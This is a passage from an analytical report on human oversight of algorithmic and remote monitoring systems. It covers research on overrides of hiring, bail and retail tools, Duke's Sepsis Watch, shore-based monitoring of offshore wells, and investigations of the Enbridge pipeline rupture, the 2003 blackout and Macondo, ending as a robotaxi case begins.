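In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince used only outcomes the county could observe. They checked whether investigations led to further action and whether screened-out children went two months without another report. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate and may have made decisions to screen out slightly less accurate. These measures show whether the office's work changed, but not whether a particular override was right.

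### Managers, judges and merchants

Studies in other fields have tackled the problem more directly, and they are mostly bad news for human discretion.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers learned whether each applicant was in the top, middle or bottom group but could still hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception when, for example, a manager hired someone from the middle group while a top scorer was available. Using the test increased the average time new employees stayed by about 15%, according to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

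Nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, so Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who faced similar groups of applicants. They found that managers who appeared to go against the test more often ended up with hires who left sooner, on average. Groups that look similar in the data may still differ, and a manager might accept shorter stays in return for better work. The researchers checked output per hour at some of the firms and found no evidence of this trade-off.

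Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the hiring test because of bias or mistakes, not only because they know more. Some of the overrides may still have been good decisions, but a comparison of averages can't identify them. The managers' main duty was to fill vacancies, which gave them a reason to hire whoever was ready to start.

Bail judges have a worse record with overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, even though judges meet the defendant and the algorithm has only data. Most judges' overrides were no better than random. The data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

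The selective labels problem here is that a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date. Angelova and colleagues developed quasi-experimental methods to deal with it. Such methods use differences in treatment that arise more or less by chance. For instance, if similar defendants come before a strict judge and a lenient one, the people only the lenient judge releases provide some evidence of how those the strict judge detains would have behaved. The result is still an estimate, and it depends on the defendants being comparable.

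Angelova and colleagues report that the remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. Only a small minority of judges therefore use discretion well in bail decisions. It would be hard to use this finding to decide which judges may override, because a court that picked its best judges from a short record would partly be selecting for luck.

A retailer can measure the effect of overrides more easily, because it can let the software decide for some products and people decide for others, then compare the profits. Kesavan and Kushwaha ran a field experiment at a company that sells car parts, reported in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020). Overall, merchants' overrides significantly reduced profitability. Merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, but worse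 on mature and declining products.

This exception is the easiest to act on because the company can recognise a growing product before anyone makes a decision. The exception probably arises because the software has years of sales data for an old product but little for a growing one, while a merchant may know why customers have started to buy the growing product.

### When overriding helps

The Allegheny staff and the bail judges had seemingly opposite records with overrides, but they faced different tasks. The staff did well at spotting wrong scores from a tool that had malfunctioned, while the judges were trying to improve on an algorithm that was working normally. The same person could easily be good at the first task and bad at the second. A malfunction can produce a large error that contradicts available records, whereas a working model's mistakes mostly can't be detected from its data.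 Finding those mistakes requires other information that predicts the outcome, which a short meeting with a defendant may not provide.

A supervisor watching a tank gauge worries mainly about malfunctions, so the Allegheny result is more relevant. But it does not justify letting experienced staff adjust a working model whenever a case feels unusual. The bail and hiring studies suggest that most such adjustments are worthless or harmful.

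In the more convincing examples of useful discretion, staff knew a specific fact that the software lacked and its meaning was clear, such as that a father was in jail or a relative was visiting. A general impression that a family seems fine doesn't meet that standard, nor does an untested theory about how the software works.

Overrides also depend on who gets the blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendation may change what a judge risks by making a decision, since a judge who releases someone on the software's advice can point to that advice if things go wrong.

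Elections have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges had presumably learned nothing new about defendants in the weeks before the election.

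### What an override rate can show

Organisations often keep track of how frequently staff override a system, because it is easy to count. The number says very little by itself. Suppose that software flags 100 cases and 20 of the flags are wrong (again, the numbers are invented):

| | Wrong flags overridden | Correct flags overridden | Override rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who spot every wrong flag | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20% | 0 |
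| Staff who override at random | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 20% | 32 |
| Staff who never override | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0% | 20 |

The best and worst performing offices have the same override rate, and the office that never overrides performs somewhere between them. A manager who saw only the rates could not tell whether encouraging more overrides would help.

Estimates of how often Allegheny supervisors overrode mandatory flags differ. Cheng and colleagues report a rate of 21.0%, while the 66% investigation rate that De-Arteaga and colleagues found for the same kind of flag implies 34%. The lower figure counts children and uses corrected scores, while the higher one uses the flags that staff actually saw. The two figures also cover different periods and exclude different cases.

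Pressure from above can also change the override rate. Allegheny staff told Kawakami and colleagues about monthly meetings at which analysts discussed how often staff overrode mandatory flags. Nobody had announced a limit, but some staff felt they had exceeded one and sometimes followed the score against their own judgement. Staff also had to explain each override in writing, which the tool's designers hoped would make them reflect. They found this tedious, and the replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right. Some stopped commenting. In an office like this, managers might mistake a fall in overrides for growing trust in the tool.

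A steady override rate can also be a warning, because it can hide a large change in a tool's recommendations. US immigration officers used a risk tool that recommended detaining or releasing people. In June 2017, it stopped recommending release. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers then became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, though the tool made that recommendation much more often. Their supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they chose release.

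The override rate is more useful as a reason to ask questions. If staff never override a tool with known errors, somebody should find out whether they check its output and whether they feel free to disagree with it. If one person overrides far more than colleagues with similar cases, it is worth reading that person's reasons before deciding whether they have poor judgement or know something the others don't.

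To learn whether staff override at the right moments, an organisation needs to compare how often they override when the system is wrong and when it is right. De-Arteaga and colleagues could make this comparison because the county still had the scores staff had seen. The researchers could not reproduce the fault afterwards, so if the county had kept only the corrected scores, no one could have identified the decisions staff made after seeing a wrong score.

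## Studies of remote monitoring in hospitals and on drilling rigs

Records of overrides show what staff decided but little of the conversation beforehand, so researchers have to watch people at work or ask them about it. Researchers did both at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, where nurses use software called Sepsis Watch to monitor emergency patients they cannot see.

Sepsis is an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can make organs fail. Early treatment helps, but the symptoms resemble those of other illnesses. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) note that doctors have no single accepted definition of sepsis, and that experts who reviewed the same cases often disagreed about which patients had it.

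### One alert at Duke

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. One nurse gave an example of a call about a man who had come in with a cough. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, describe the system behind such calls. Put together, his case would go roughly like this:

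1. Emergency staff enter the man's vital signs, test results and medicines in his electronic record.
2. Sepsis Watch copies new entries every five minutes and checks whether he already meets the hospital's criteria for sepsis. Once an hour, a deep-learning model estimates the chance that he will meet them within the next four hours.
3. The estimate is high, so a red card appears on a tablet. A nurse from the rapid response team, which helps deteriorating patients all over the hospital, carries the tablet along with other duties. (A black card would mean that he already met the criteria.)
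4. The nurse opens his chart and reads his complaint, history, test results and medicines, and the notes that emergency staff have written.
5. The nurse phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for him, mentions the cough and the treatment he has already had, and asks whether the doctor is thinking of sepsis.
6. The doctor dismisses the alert, asks the nurse to keep watching, or starts treatment.
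7. If the doctor starts treatment, the nurse tracks the tests and drugs due within three and six hours, and phones the bedside nurse about anything outstanding.

On an average day about 14 patients met the criteria and another seven were at high risk, so the nurses had around 21 patients to discuss. The nurses are remote supervisors and cannot override anyone. The doctor, who is the operator, has to confirm the diagnosis before a patient goes on the treatment list.

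In the last step, the nurse originally phoned a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass the message to the bedside. The team soon changed this because the information needed to go directly to the people treating the patient.

### What the chart could add

According to Duke Health, the model uses 86 variables, including vital signs, test results and medical history. The nurses looked for context beyond the score, and one said that the emergency staff's notes were the most useful part of the chart. For example, a note might explain that a patient's fast heartbeat began after an asthma treatment.

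But a chart contains only what somebody has typed, and Sepsis Watch had no direct connection to the bedside monitors. If a patient looked grey or seemed confused, the nurse upstairs would learn of it only from a note or from the doctor on the phone.

Nurses felt uncomfortable judging a patient from a nearly empty chart, so they sometimes waited for more entries before they called the doctor. Sandhu and colleagues point out that the model already predicted well in the first hour after a patient arrived, and think the hospital should change the process to prevent this delay. They are probably right, because the procedure required a call about every high-risk patient, whatever the extra entries showed. Waiting could only make the nurse more confident or the doctor more willing to listen, and it delayed treatment for patients who did have sepsis.

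The doctors had a different complaint. One said that an order for blood cultures would reliably bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The developers had included doctors' actions among the model's inputs because this made its predictions more accurate. But a doctor who orders blood cultures already suspects an infection, so an alert based on that order mostly repeats the doctor's own suspicion. The alert can still be informative to a nurse, but it gives the doctor who ordered the test almost no new information and does not independently verify the suspicion.

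One doctor's impression does not show how often this happened. But after the interviews, the hospital responded to the general problem by no longer requiring calls about patients whose doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or already started treatment.

Doctors also reported patients whom the system had missed. One doctor had sent at least two patients to intensive care without receiving a call about them. The nurses' app displayed every emergency patient, but busy nurses had no reason to open the chart of a patient with a low score. A nurse who relies on the card colours to decide which charts to open will miss the patients the model misses.

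### Calling a doctor who outranks you

Before Sepsis Watch, the nurses had hardly any contact with the emergency physicians. Afterward, they had to phone senior doctors and raise a diagnosis, which reversed the usual chain of command. One nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?" (Hao, 2023, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*). Some doctors suspected that the calls had to do with lawsuits.

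In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins use "repair work" to mean fitting a new system into a workplace whose habits it has disrupted. The nurses did this by avoiding calls around shift changes, asking whether it was a good time to talk, and mentioning a detail from the chart to show that they had read it. They also waited until they had several patients from one part of the department, then discussed them in a single call.

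Grouping patients into fewer calls is polite, but it delays warnings from a system meant to give them early. Hao reports that the nurses settled on one call a day, whereas Sandhu and colleagues mention only that the nurses grouped patients to reduce the number of calls. With one call a day, many predictions about the next four hours would arrive after those hours had passed.

Doctors sometimes asked the Sepsis Watch nurses why the model rated a patient as high risk. The nurses could answer questions about the patient's chart but could not explain the score. Dina Sarro, who helped lead the nurses, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer because an algorithm had produced the score. This matters because doctors are used to checking a colleague's judgement by questioning it. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023), a conceptual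 paper on oversight in British hospitals, describes how senior doctors ask juniors for the reasoning behind a decision and expect them to admit uncertainty.

The nurses generally gave way when a doctor disagreed with them. One gave a good reason for deferring: "I'm looking at a computer screen. I don't actually see the patients themselves." Another said it would be hard to press a doctor who did not know her or her job, which is a reason to keep quiet even when the doctor is wrong. A count of how often nurses deferred would not separate these two reasons.

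The hardest disagreements concerned patients who looked well. Doctors were reluctant to treat someone with stable vital signs, and a nurse objected that the whole purpose was to catch patients before they became unstable. If the model can detect sepsis hours before symptoms appear, a healthy appearance is weaker evidence against the alert than it seems at the bedside, because local context covers only the patient's current condition. Doctors still had reason to be cautious, since unnecessary antibiotics do harm and some of these alerts were false.

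These accounts come from a small group of people. Four of the 15 people interviewed by Sandhu and colleagues had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, and so had several of the researchers. *Repairing Innovation* partly offsets this overlap because it draws on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation by an independently funded anthropologist, though she was not fully independent, since she also wrote a paper with the developers. The interviews are still convincing about the delays, because the delays were awkward for the hospital and nobody had planned them.

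### Whether patients did better

None of this shows whether Sepsis Watch saved lives. Between March and August 2018, before the launch that November, 51% of emergency patients with sepsis received three key items of care within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. Hao reports that managers and clinicians believed the system then dramatically reduced deaths, but calls the evidence anecdotal. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits Sepsis Watch with improving treatment, but the figures it cites for antibiotics and blood cultures come from before the launch.

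Duke planned to compare patients before and after the launch. The team considered assigning patients at random but feared that staff trained on the system would apply what they had learned to the comparison patients. A before-and-after comparison avoids that problem, but anything else that changed in the meantime could account for the result.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) used this design for a different model in two emergency departments. The share of patients receiving all recommended care rose by 5.0 percentage points, and the rate of in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Nurses reported telling a doctor of their concern in only about 55% of cases, and patients in those cases got antibiotics sooner. Telling a doctor may have sped up treatment, but nurses may also have done so more readily when a patient was obviously ill, which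 could itself explain the quicker treatment.

The TELESCOPE trial (2024) was a stronger test. It randomly divided 30 intensive care units in Brazil, none of which routinely had a specialist leading daily rounds, into two groups. One group continued as usual. In the other, a specialist led the daily round by video link, and the remote team also supplied treatment protocols and met each unit's staff monthly to discuss its performance.

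The units treated more than 15,000 patients during the trial. They stayed in intensive care for an average of 8.1 days with the remote service and 7.1 days without it. After the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences between the units, neither length of stay nor deaths in hospital differed by a statistically significant amount.

This result is disappointing for remote rounds in units like these, but it is little evidence about the effect of missing context. The bedside staff took part in the rounds and could tell the specialist what they had noticed. The specialists may still have missed things they would have seen in person. Or the local staff may have lacked the time or equipment to follow good advice, or may already have been doing most of what the specialists recommended. The trial can't separate these explanations because it compared the whole service with no service.

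A daily round is also a different job from watching for alarms. To measure what specialists lose by working remotely, a trial would need to give every unit a specialist and vary what the specialist can see or ask. For example, one group of specialists might get only the chart, while another gets the chart and ten minutes with the bedside nurse.

### Watching a well from shore

Teams that monitor oil rigs remotely are further away than those that monitor hospital patients, and may have less time. The National Academies' *Application of Remote Real-Time Monitoring to Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016), written six years after the Macondo blowout, examines the practice of sending live data from offshore wells to engineers on land. Its expert committee heard from the industry at a workshop and visited monitoring centres run by companies including Shell, Chevron and BP.

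The committee discusses kicks more closely than any other danger. While a crew drills, the well is full of drilling mud, a heavy fluid whose pressure holds back the oil, gas and water in the rock. A kick occurs when that pressure is too low and any of these fluids enter the well. If the crew does not control it, a kick can become a blowout.

When fluid enters a well, it pushes mud out, so more mud returns than the pumps sent down and the level rises in the pits, the tanks that hold the mud. The driller therefore watches the pit levels, the pump volumes, the weight and return flow of the mud, and pressures on the rig and down the hole. A mud logger, who monitors the returning mud, or the oil company's representative on the rig provides a second check.

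The driller also needs to know what everyone else is doing, which valves are open, where the pipes lead and whether the cranes are working. The mud level in a pit can rise because someone has pumped in mud from another tank. On a floating rig, a crane swinging a heavy load can tilt the deck and shift the mud.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a crew transfers 30 barrels into a pit. An engineer on shore who does not know about the transfer mistakes the gain for a kick. Now suppose that the crew pumps 30 barrels out of the pit and its level stays the same. Another 30 barrels have flowed in, possibly from the rock, but the engineer sees a steady line. The second error is more dangerous because the reading is reassuring, as it was with the gauge on Tank 912. Unlike that gauge, the pit sensor works perfectly, but the engineer does not know what the crew is doing.

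Engineers on shore receive only a small share of a rig's data. One company told the committee that one of its rigs produced more than 6,000 data streams, and that it sent about 60 of them to land. This is partly because bandwidth is limited and partly because the rig's owner and various service companies each collect some of the data, and the oil company running the project may not have a contractual right to all of it. With so few streams, the engineers also have fewer duplicate measurements to help them catch a faulty sensor.

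One per cent could be enough if it were well chosen, but the National Academies committee didn't think it usually was. The committee called the lack of situation awareness on shore an important problem in current operations.

### The argument for and against a shore team

The best argument for a shore team is that drillers have to operate equipment while they watch for kicks, and an emergency adds noise and worry. Someone on shore can concentrate on well control alone. A shore centre can also bring in a geologist or a well designer within minutes, without a helicopter flight, and compare one rig's equipment with the same equipment elsewhere.

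However, the committee warned that data without context could lead to wrong decisions. A second group monitoring the well can also create doubt about who is in charge. It is universal practice for the driller to make the immediate decisions, and a call from shore at the wrong moment could distract the driller from making one.

The committee also worried that rig crews would become less vigilant if they knew that someone on shore was watching too. It insisted that the shore team never replace the crew as the main protection against kicks. The flight experiments give some reason to doubt that writing this into a procedure would keep crews vigilant, since adding a second crew member did not reduce the number of missed events.

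The committee set out conditions for a shore team to be useful in detecting kicks early:

- The team receives the right data, including information about what is happening on the rig.
- Its members have training in well control and preferably experience of it.
- They have a direct line to the rig and an agreed procedure for using it, so that they can work with the crew without distracting them.
- They do not have too many wells to watch, or office work to do at the same time.
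- They can quickly reach specialists in well design, engineering and geology, and so can the crew.

Most of these depend on staffing and money. The first is harder because someone has to decide in advance which activities matter and then record them. A sensor can monitor a valve but not a decision to borrow a tank for an hour, which people may only mention in conversation on deck.

Elsewhere in the same report, the committee was less strict and wrote that a shore centre that only advises the rig would benefit from situation awareness but does not strictly need it, since the crew can explain things when they have time. This seems fine for advice on next week's drilling plan, but the crew has no time to explain during a kick, so the list of conditions rightly requires the information beforehand.

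NASA's example shows how much more a remote team needs when it has the main responsibility. The crew of the International Space Station is too small to monitor all of the station's systems, so controllers on the ground do much of the monitoring. They have several instruments for each critical measurement, a standard way to decide whether an instrument is working, and a procedure for when one fails. Ground staff and astronauts also meet in person before a mission, partly so that the astronauts don't see the ground team as people who record their mistakes. The Duke nurses, by contrast, had to win over doctors whom most of them had never met.

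In 2016, offshore drilling had no instrumentation comparable to NASA's. Companies worried that more sensors would mean more unreliable readings, because crews already struggled to maintain the sensors they had. The committee thought software that cross-checks sensors could reduce the problem.

### Who decides, and who may call

Industry representatives unanimously told the committee that decisions should stay on the rig. They may well be right, given what shore teams cannot see, but they also had a stake in the answer. The committee was advising a government regulator on whether to make more use of remote monitoring, and companies were reluctant to have officials on land second-guess their drillers. The argument also cannot apply to platforms that have no crew, since people at the nearest staffed site make every decision for them remotely.

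When a rig has a crew, an engineer on shore who notices something odd is in much the same position as a Sepsis Watch nurse. Someone has to decide whether to call, whom to call, and what to do if the answer is unconvincing. The committee called for explicit rules on how to raise and escalate a concern. Companies with shore centres already had such rules, but they differed from company to company, which could confuse contractors who move between them.

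The committee's advice on people and procedures is probably less dated than its account of the software. In 2016 it knew of no proven automatic kick detector on the market and considered experienced people on the rig the most reliable way to detect a kick. Engineers have since applied machine learning to the problem, so neither statement can be assumed to hold for current equipment. A better detector would still have to account for the borrowed tank. If it receives only the data that reaches shore, it lacks the same information as the engineers there, so its agreement with them adds little.

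### Does a remote watcher make people on site relax?

The rig committee feared that crews would pay less attention with a team watching from shore, but doctors at Duke reported the opposite. One said Sepsis Watch had made the emergency department more vigilant, and described imagining "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down. Some doctors who distrusted an alert still watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner.

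Remote monitoring could make local staff more alert in some cases and less alert in others. A doctor who expects a phone call has a reason to think about sepsis before it comes, whereas a driller who never hears from shore may start to assume that silence means all is well. The Duke interviews took place within six months of the launch, so they may not show what happens if the novelty wears off.

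Neither kind of evidence can settle the question. Interviews found an effect that nobody had asked about, but people are poor judges of their own attention. The students, for example, looked at a gauge without noticing what it showed. The committee could draw on many companies' experience and consider accidents too rare for any trial to include. But it offered no measurements of what drillers do when someone else is watching, so its warning is an informed guess.

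A trial like TELESCOPE could fail to detect local staff relaxing because remote specialists are watching. If the specialists caught some problems and the local staff missed others, the two would cancel out in the average length of stay. Researchers would have to measure attention directly, for instance by comparing how quickly drillers on a simulator notice a rising pit level when they believe a shore team is watching and when they believe they are alone.

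## Accident investigations of pipelines, power grids, wells and driverless taxis

After a serious accident, investigators can read the alarm logs, play back phone calls and question everyone who was on duty. Researchers watching ordinary work seldom get this access. One of the fullest accounts from such an investigation concerns an oil pipeline in Michigan. The case resembles the leak example with invented numbers, except that nobody in the control room asked whether people near the pipe could smell oil.

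### A ruptured pipeline in Michigan

Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Its owner, Enbridge, ran it from a control centre in Edmonton, Alberta. At 5.58 pm on Sunday 25 July 2010, the pipe split open in a wetland near the town of Marshall. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found that staff in Edmonton did not learn of the rupture for more than 17 hours. About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped. They had pumped 81% of it into the broken pipe during two attempts to restart the line.

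Enbridge called the people who ran its pipelines "operators". This section calls them "controllers" for clarity, because they worked more than a thousand miles from Marshall and depended on transmitted data.

The leak-detection software used live pressures, flows, temperatures and densities to calculate how the oil should be moving through the pipe, then compared the result with the flow meter readings. An alarm went off if a section of pipe took in much more oil than it delivered. The software compared the totals over five minutes, 20 minutes and two hours because smaller leaks take longer to detect.

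These calculations assume that liquid fills the pipe. If the pressure drops too low, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a gap in the liquid, which engineers call column separation. This is common on high ground and can also occur during startups and shutdowns. Oil pumped in afterwards fills the gap instead of coming out at the other end, so the alarm can go off when there is no leak. Enbridge's analysts therefore had instructions to treat the software as unreliable whenever it showed column separation.

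But a rupture drains the pipe and leaves a gap, which the software displayed as column separation too. Staff disregarded a leak alarm because of a sign that a large leak would also produce.

### Why the alarm seemed false

The controller was in the last minutes of stopping the pumps for a planned ten-hour shutdown when the pipe broke. The Marshall pumping station, just upstream of the break, stopped automatically, and the controller's screen showed alarms for low and invalid pressure. Five minutes later he got the five-minute leak alarm, the most serious of the three. A shift lead passed it to the analyst responsible for the leak-detection software, who soon called back to say that column separation near Marshall had caused it.

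The alarm then cleared, which reassured the controller and the colleague mentoring him, although the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero. The alarm cleared only because the pumps had stopped. With no oil flowing, the software had no imbalance to detect. The analysts' supervisor told investigators that this was common knowledge, but neither the controllers' procedures nor the analysts' mentioned it.

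Experience made column separation seem a plausible explanation. One analyst said it accounted for three in five of the calls he received in a typical shift. Few controllers had ever dealt with a rupture. They practised responding to leaks on a simulator every year, but one said the simulator did not include the leak-detection alarms.

However, the analyst was describing Enbridge's whole network. On Line 6B, staff had attributed only three alarms to column separation, all in the previous ten months and none near Marshall. The land there is also fairly flat, and the pipe rises by no more than 100 feet before the next pumping station. A controller in Edmonton could have looked up both the alarm history and the terrain.

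The analyst's job also contributed to the mistake. Enbridge had created the post two years earlier. At first analysts had to say whether the software was working, but over time they also had to say whether to shut a pipeline down. Under their flowchart, they were still supposed to report that the software showed column separation, that it was unreliable in that state, and that the decision belonged to the controller, but the control room expected a simple "valid" or "false".

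An unreliable alarm is no evidence for or against a leak, so the controller has to check something else, such as the pressure, whereas a false alarm means there is no leak to look for. By the time the flowchart's message reached the control room, it had changed from "the alarm is unreliable" to "the alarm is false."

Controllers had no training in the leak-detection software, so it was hard for them to challenge the analyst. The NTSB's factual report, *Control Room and Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA)* (2012), reports that controllers took the analysts' interpretations as conclusive and did not always investigate further. The NTSB concluded that the analyst had in practice become the team's leader, although he had no authority over the others. It compared this to a 1990 collision at Detroit airport, where a captain just back from a long absence let his first officer navigate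 in poor visibility, and they ended up on an active runway.

### Two restarts

At 4.04 am on Monday, a new shift began to restart the line. The controller said nobody had told him about the previous evening's alarms. Enbridge required staff to brief each other at shift changes, but it did not require a written record.

Eight minutes later the leak alarm returned, and a second analyst also blamed column separation. He then realised that nobody had adjusted the software for some closed valves at another station. This omission may have produced extra signs of column separation, so there was good reason to distrust the display. But he corrected the settings at about the time the first restart ended, and the alarms came back during the second restart.

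In 1991, Enbridge staff in Edmonton attributed alarms from a ruptured pipeline in Minnesota to column separation and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour. Afterwards the company made it a rule that controllers must shut a line down if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes.

In 2010, a shift lead got around the ten-minute limit by using an unapproved draft procedure for starting a line with "known" column separation. Under the draft, the ten minutes began only after the time staff estimated they needed to fill the gap, which he put at about 20 minutes. Staff could therefore postpone the deadline by assuming they already knew what was wrong.

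They pumped for about an hour. Near the end, oil was going in at roughly 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the restart. Enbridge's procedures required staff to treat a discrepancy of more than 10% as a confirmed leak. The pressure leaving Marshall had reached 486 pounds per square inch (psi) just before the rupture, but it never rose above 3 psi while they pumped. The controller told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking.

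At 6.35 am, a shift lead phoned the supervisor on call and brought in the analyst. The supervisor saw two possibilities, a leak or column separation. The analyst said the alarm was false, and the supervisor said it sounded as if they should try again. The controller responsible for the Sarnia terminal later told investigators that he had said there might be a leak that morning, and that the analyst had dismissed the idea.

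The second restart lasted half an hour and went no better. "Something about this feels wrong," the controller said as his shift ended.

Restarting the line was a bad way to test for column separation, because if the pipe had ruptured, the test would pour hundreds of thousands of gallons into a wetland. Staff also did not accept the result. The shift lead had estimated that 20 minutes of pumping would close the gap, and when it didn't, the analyst attributed this to severe column separation.

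### Eight calls to 911

By Sunday evening, people in Marshall had the evidence that the control room in Edmonton needed. At 9.25 pm, more than six hours before the first restart, a resident called 911 about a very strong smell of "either natural gas or maybe crude oil". Firefighters searched the area and left after finding nothing, but their gas detectors probably could not have picked up the oil except at very close range. Over the next 14 hours, 911 received seven more calls about the smell. Dispatchers told the callers that the fire department had already investigated, and sent nobody else.

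None of these people called Enbridge. The company had run safety training for local emergency services that February, but the firefighters did not recognise the smell of crude oil or search along the pipeline. The NTSB attributes their mistake and the dispatchers' to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits what one already believes. They were looking for natural gas, and when they found none, they considered the matter closed.

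In Edmonton, staff treated the lack of calls as evidence that the pipe was intact. On Monday morning, a controller on the next shift reviewed the data and found the sharp drop in pressure at Marshall. A shift lead then asked Enbridge's regional manager in Chicago whether they should send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think so, because the weather was perfect, someone would have noticed the smell if the pipe had ruptured, and nobody had phoned. He was content for them to start the line a third time.

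He was right that people would notice a leak. But the lack of calls to the company was evidence against a leak only if someone who noticed one would probably have called the company. The residents of Marshall called 911, as most people would, and the information did not reach the company.

At 11.17 am, a worker from a gas and electricity company phoned the control centre to say that oil was getting into a creek. The control room began closing valves within about a minute, and at 11.41 an Enbridge employee based in Marshall confirmed oil on the ground.

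The NTSB found no evidence that anyone in the control centre had tried to get information from the Marshall area before then. A check might have taken longer on a Sunday night, but the line was already due to be idle for ten hours, so checking need not have delayed any oil. If someone had found the rupture before 4 am, roughly 160,000 gallons would have escaped, based on subtracting the oil pumped during the restarts from the total spilled.

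### A silent alarm failure in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in Ohio spread across eight US states and Ontario and cut power to about 50 million people. The US–Canadian task force that investigated it concluded that the utility FirstEnergy had not understood the deteriorating condition of its grid.

FirstEnergy's controllers in Akron, who monitored power lines across northern Ohio, relied on a program that raised an alarm whenever a line disconnected or carried too much power. Shortly after 2.14 pm the program stopped working, and nothing on the screens alerted them to the failure. The computers that ran it then failed too. The company's computer staff received automatic messages about this and restarted a machine, but they did not check with the controllers that the alarms were working again.

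Between 3.05 and 3.42 pm, three of FirstEnergy's main high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The controllers could have found the changes by checking their displays page by page, but with no alarms they had little reason to look. As with the gauge on Tank 912, the failed alarm system looked the same as it would have on a quiet shift.

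People elsewhere had better information, and some of them phoned FirstEnergy's controllers. At 2.32 pm, a neighbouring utility called about a shared line that had briefly disconnected and reconnected, for which the controllers had seen no alarm. The utility called again later to confirm what had happened. The regional grid coordinator and a nuclear power plant also called to report abnormal conditions. At about 3.42 pm, a controller finally told the computer staff that callers were reporting line failures and that nothing seemed to be updating.

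Another major line failed just before 4.06 pm, and the blackout spread within minutes. The task force estimated that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed could have prevented the blackout.

This is an omission error on a very large scale, and the controllers kept trusting their displays after several people had given them reason not to. Each call was fairly weak evidence by itself, since power lines sometimes disconnect and reconnect harmlessly, and a neighbour's instruments can be wrong. But the callers relied on different equipment, so one faulty instrument could not explain all their reports. Together, the calls provided the independent verification that the alarm program needed.

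The regional coordinator was supposed to be a second check, but its computer model of the grid was not working for much of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had fixed an error and then forgotten to switch the model's automatic updates back on.

### The pressure test at Macondo

The people who misjudged the Macondo well were on the rig above it. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the rig, the Deepwater Horizon, was preparing to leave the well in the Gulf of Mexico for another rig to finish. They had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to keep out oil and gas, and they had to check whether it had sealed the well before they removed the drilling mud.

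They used a negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock, then closes the well and watches. If the seal is sound, the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows. A rise in pressure means something is probably leaking in.

The pressure on the drill pipe, which runs down into the well, kept rising after the crew released it and eventually reached about 1,400 psi. According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, witnesses recalled a senior crew member attributing this to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud higher up pressed on a rubber seal and squeezed the fluid below. The commission's expert advisers did not believe this could explain the reading.

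The crew then tried the test on the kill line, a narrower pipe that leads into the same well. Nothing flowed from it, and they accepted this as a pass, although the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. Both pipes should have been open to the same space, so their pressures should have matched. A good seal could not explain the difference, which could have come from a blockage or a closed valve. About two hours later, gas reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people.

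The crew had local context, and software had not misled them. They had the raw pressures, knew what they had pumped and which valves they had opened, and could talk in person. They used this knowledge to explain away a reading they should have taken at face value.

A remote engineer nearly caught the error. The commission's chief counsel reported that BP's representative on the rig spoke by phone to an engineer in Houston about an hour before the explosion and mentioned the two pressures. By the engineer's account, he replied that a properly arranged test could not give pressure on one pipe and none on the other. The representative said he was satisfied with the test. The engineer felt he did not know the full context and did not pursue the matter.

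An engineer on shore usually has good reason to defer to someone who has watched a test from start to finish. But this objection followed from how the pipes were connected and didn't depend on anything only the crew could see. The crew was also explaining away a danger, so its explanation deserved less deference than a warning would have, especially since another test would have cost almost nothing compared with a blowout.

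### A school bus in Austin

Just before 8 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes what happened next:

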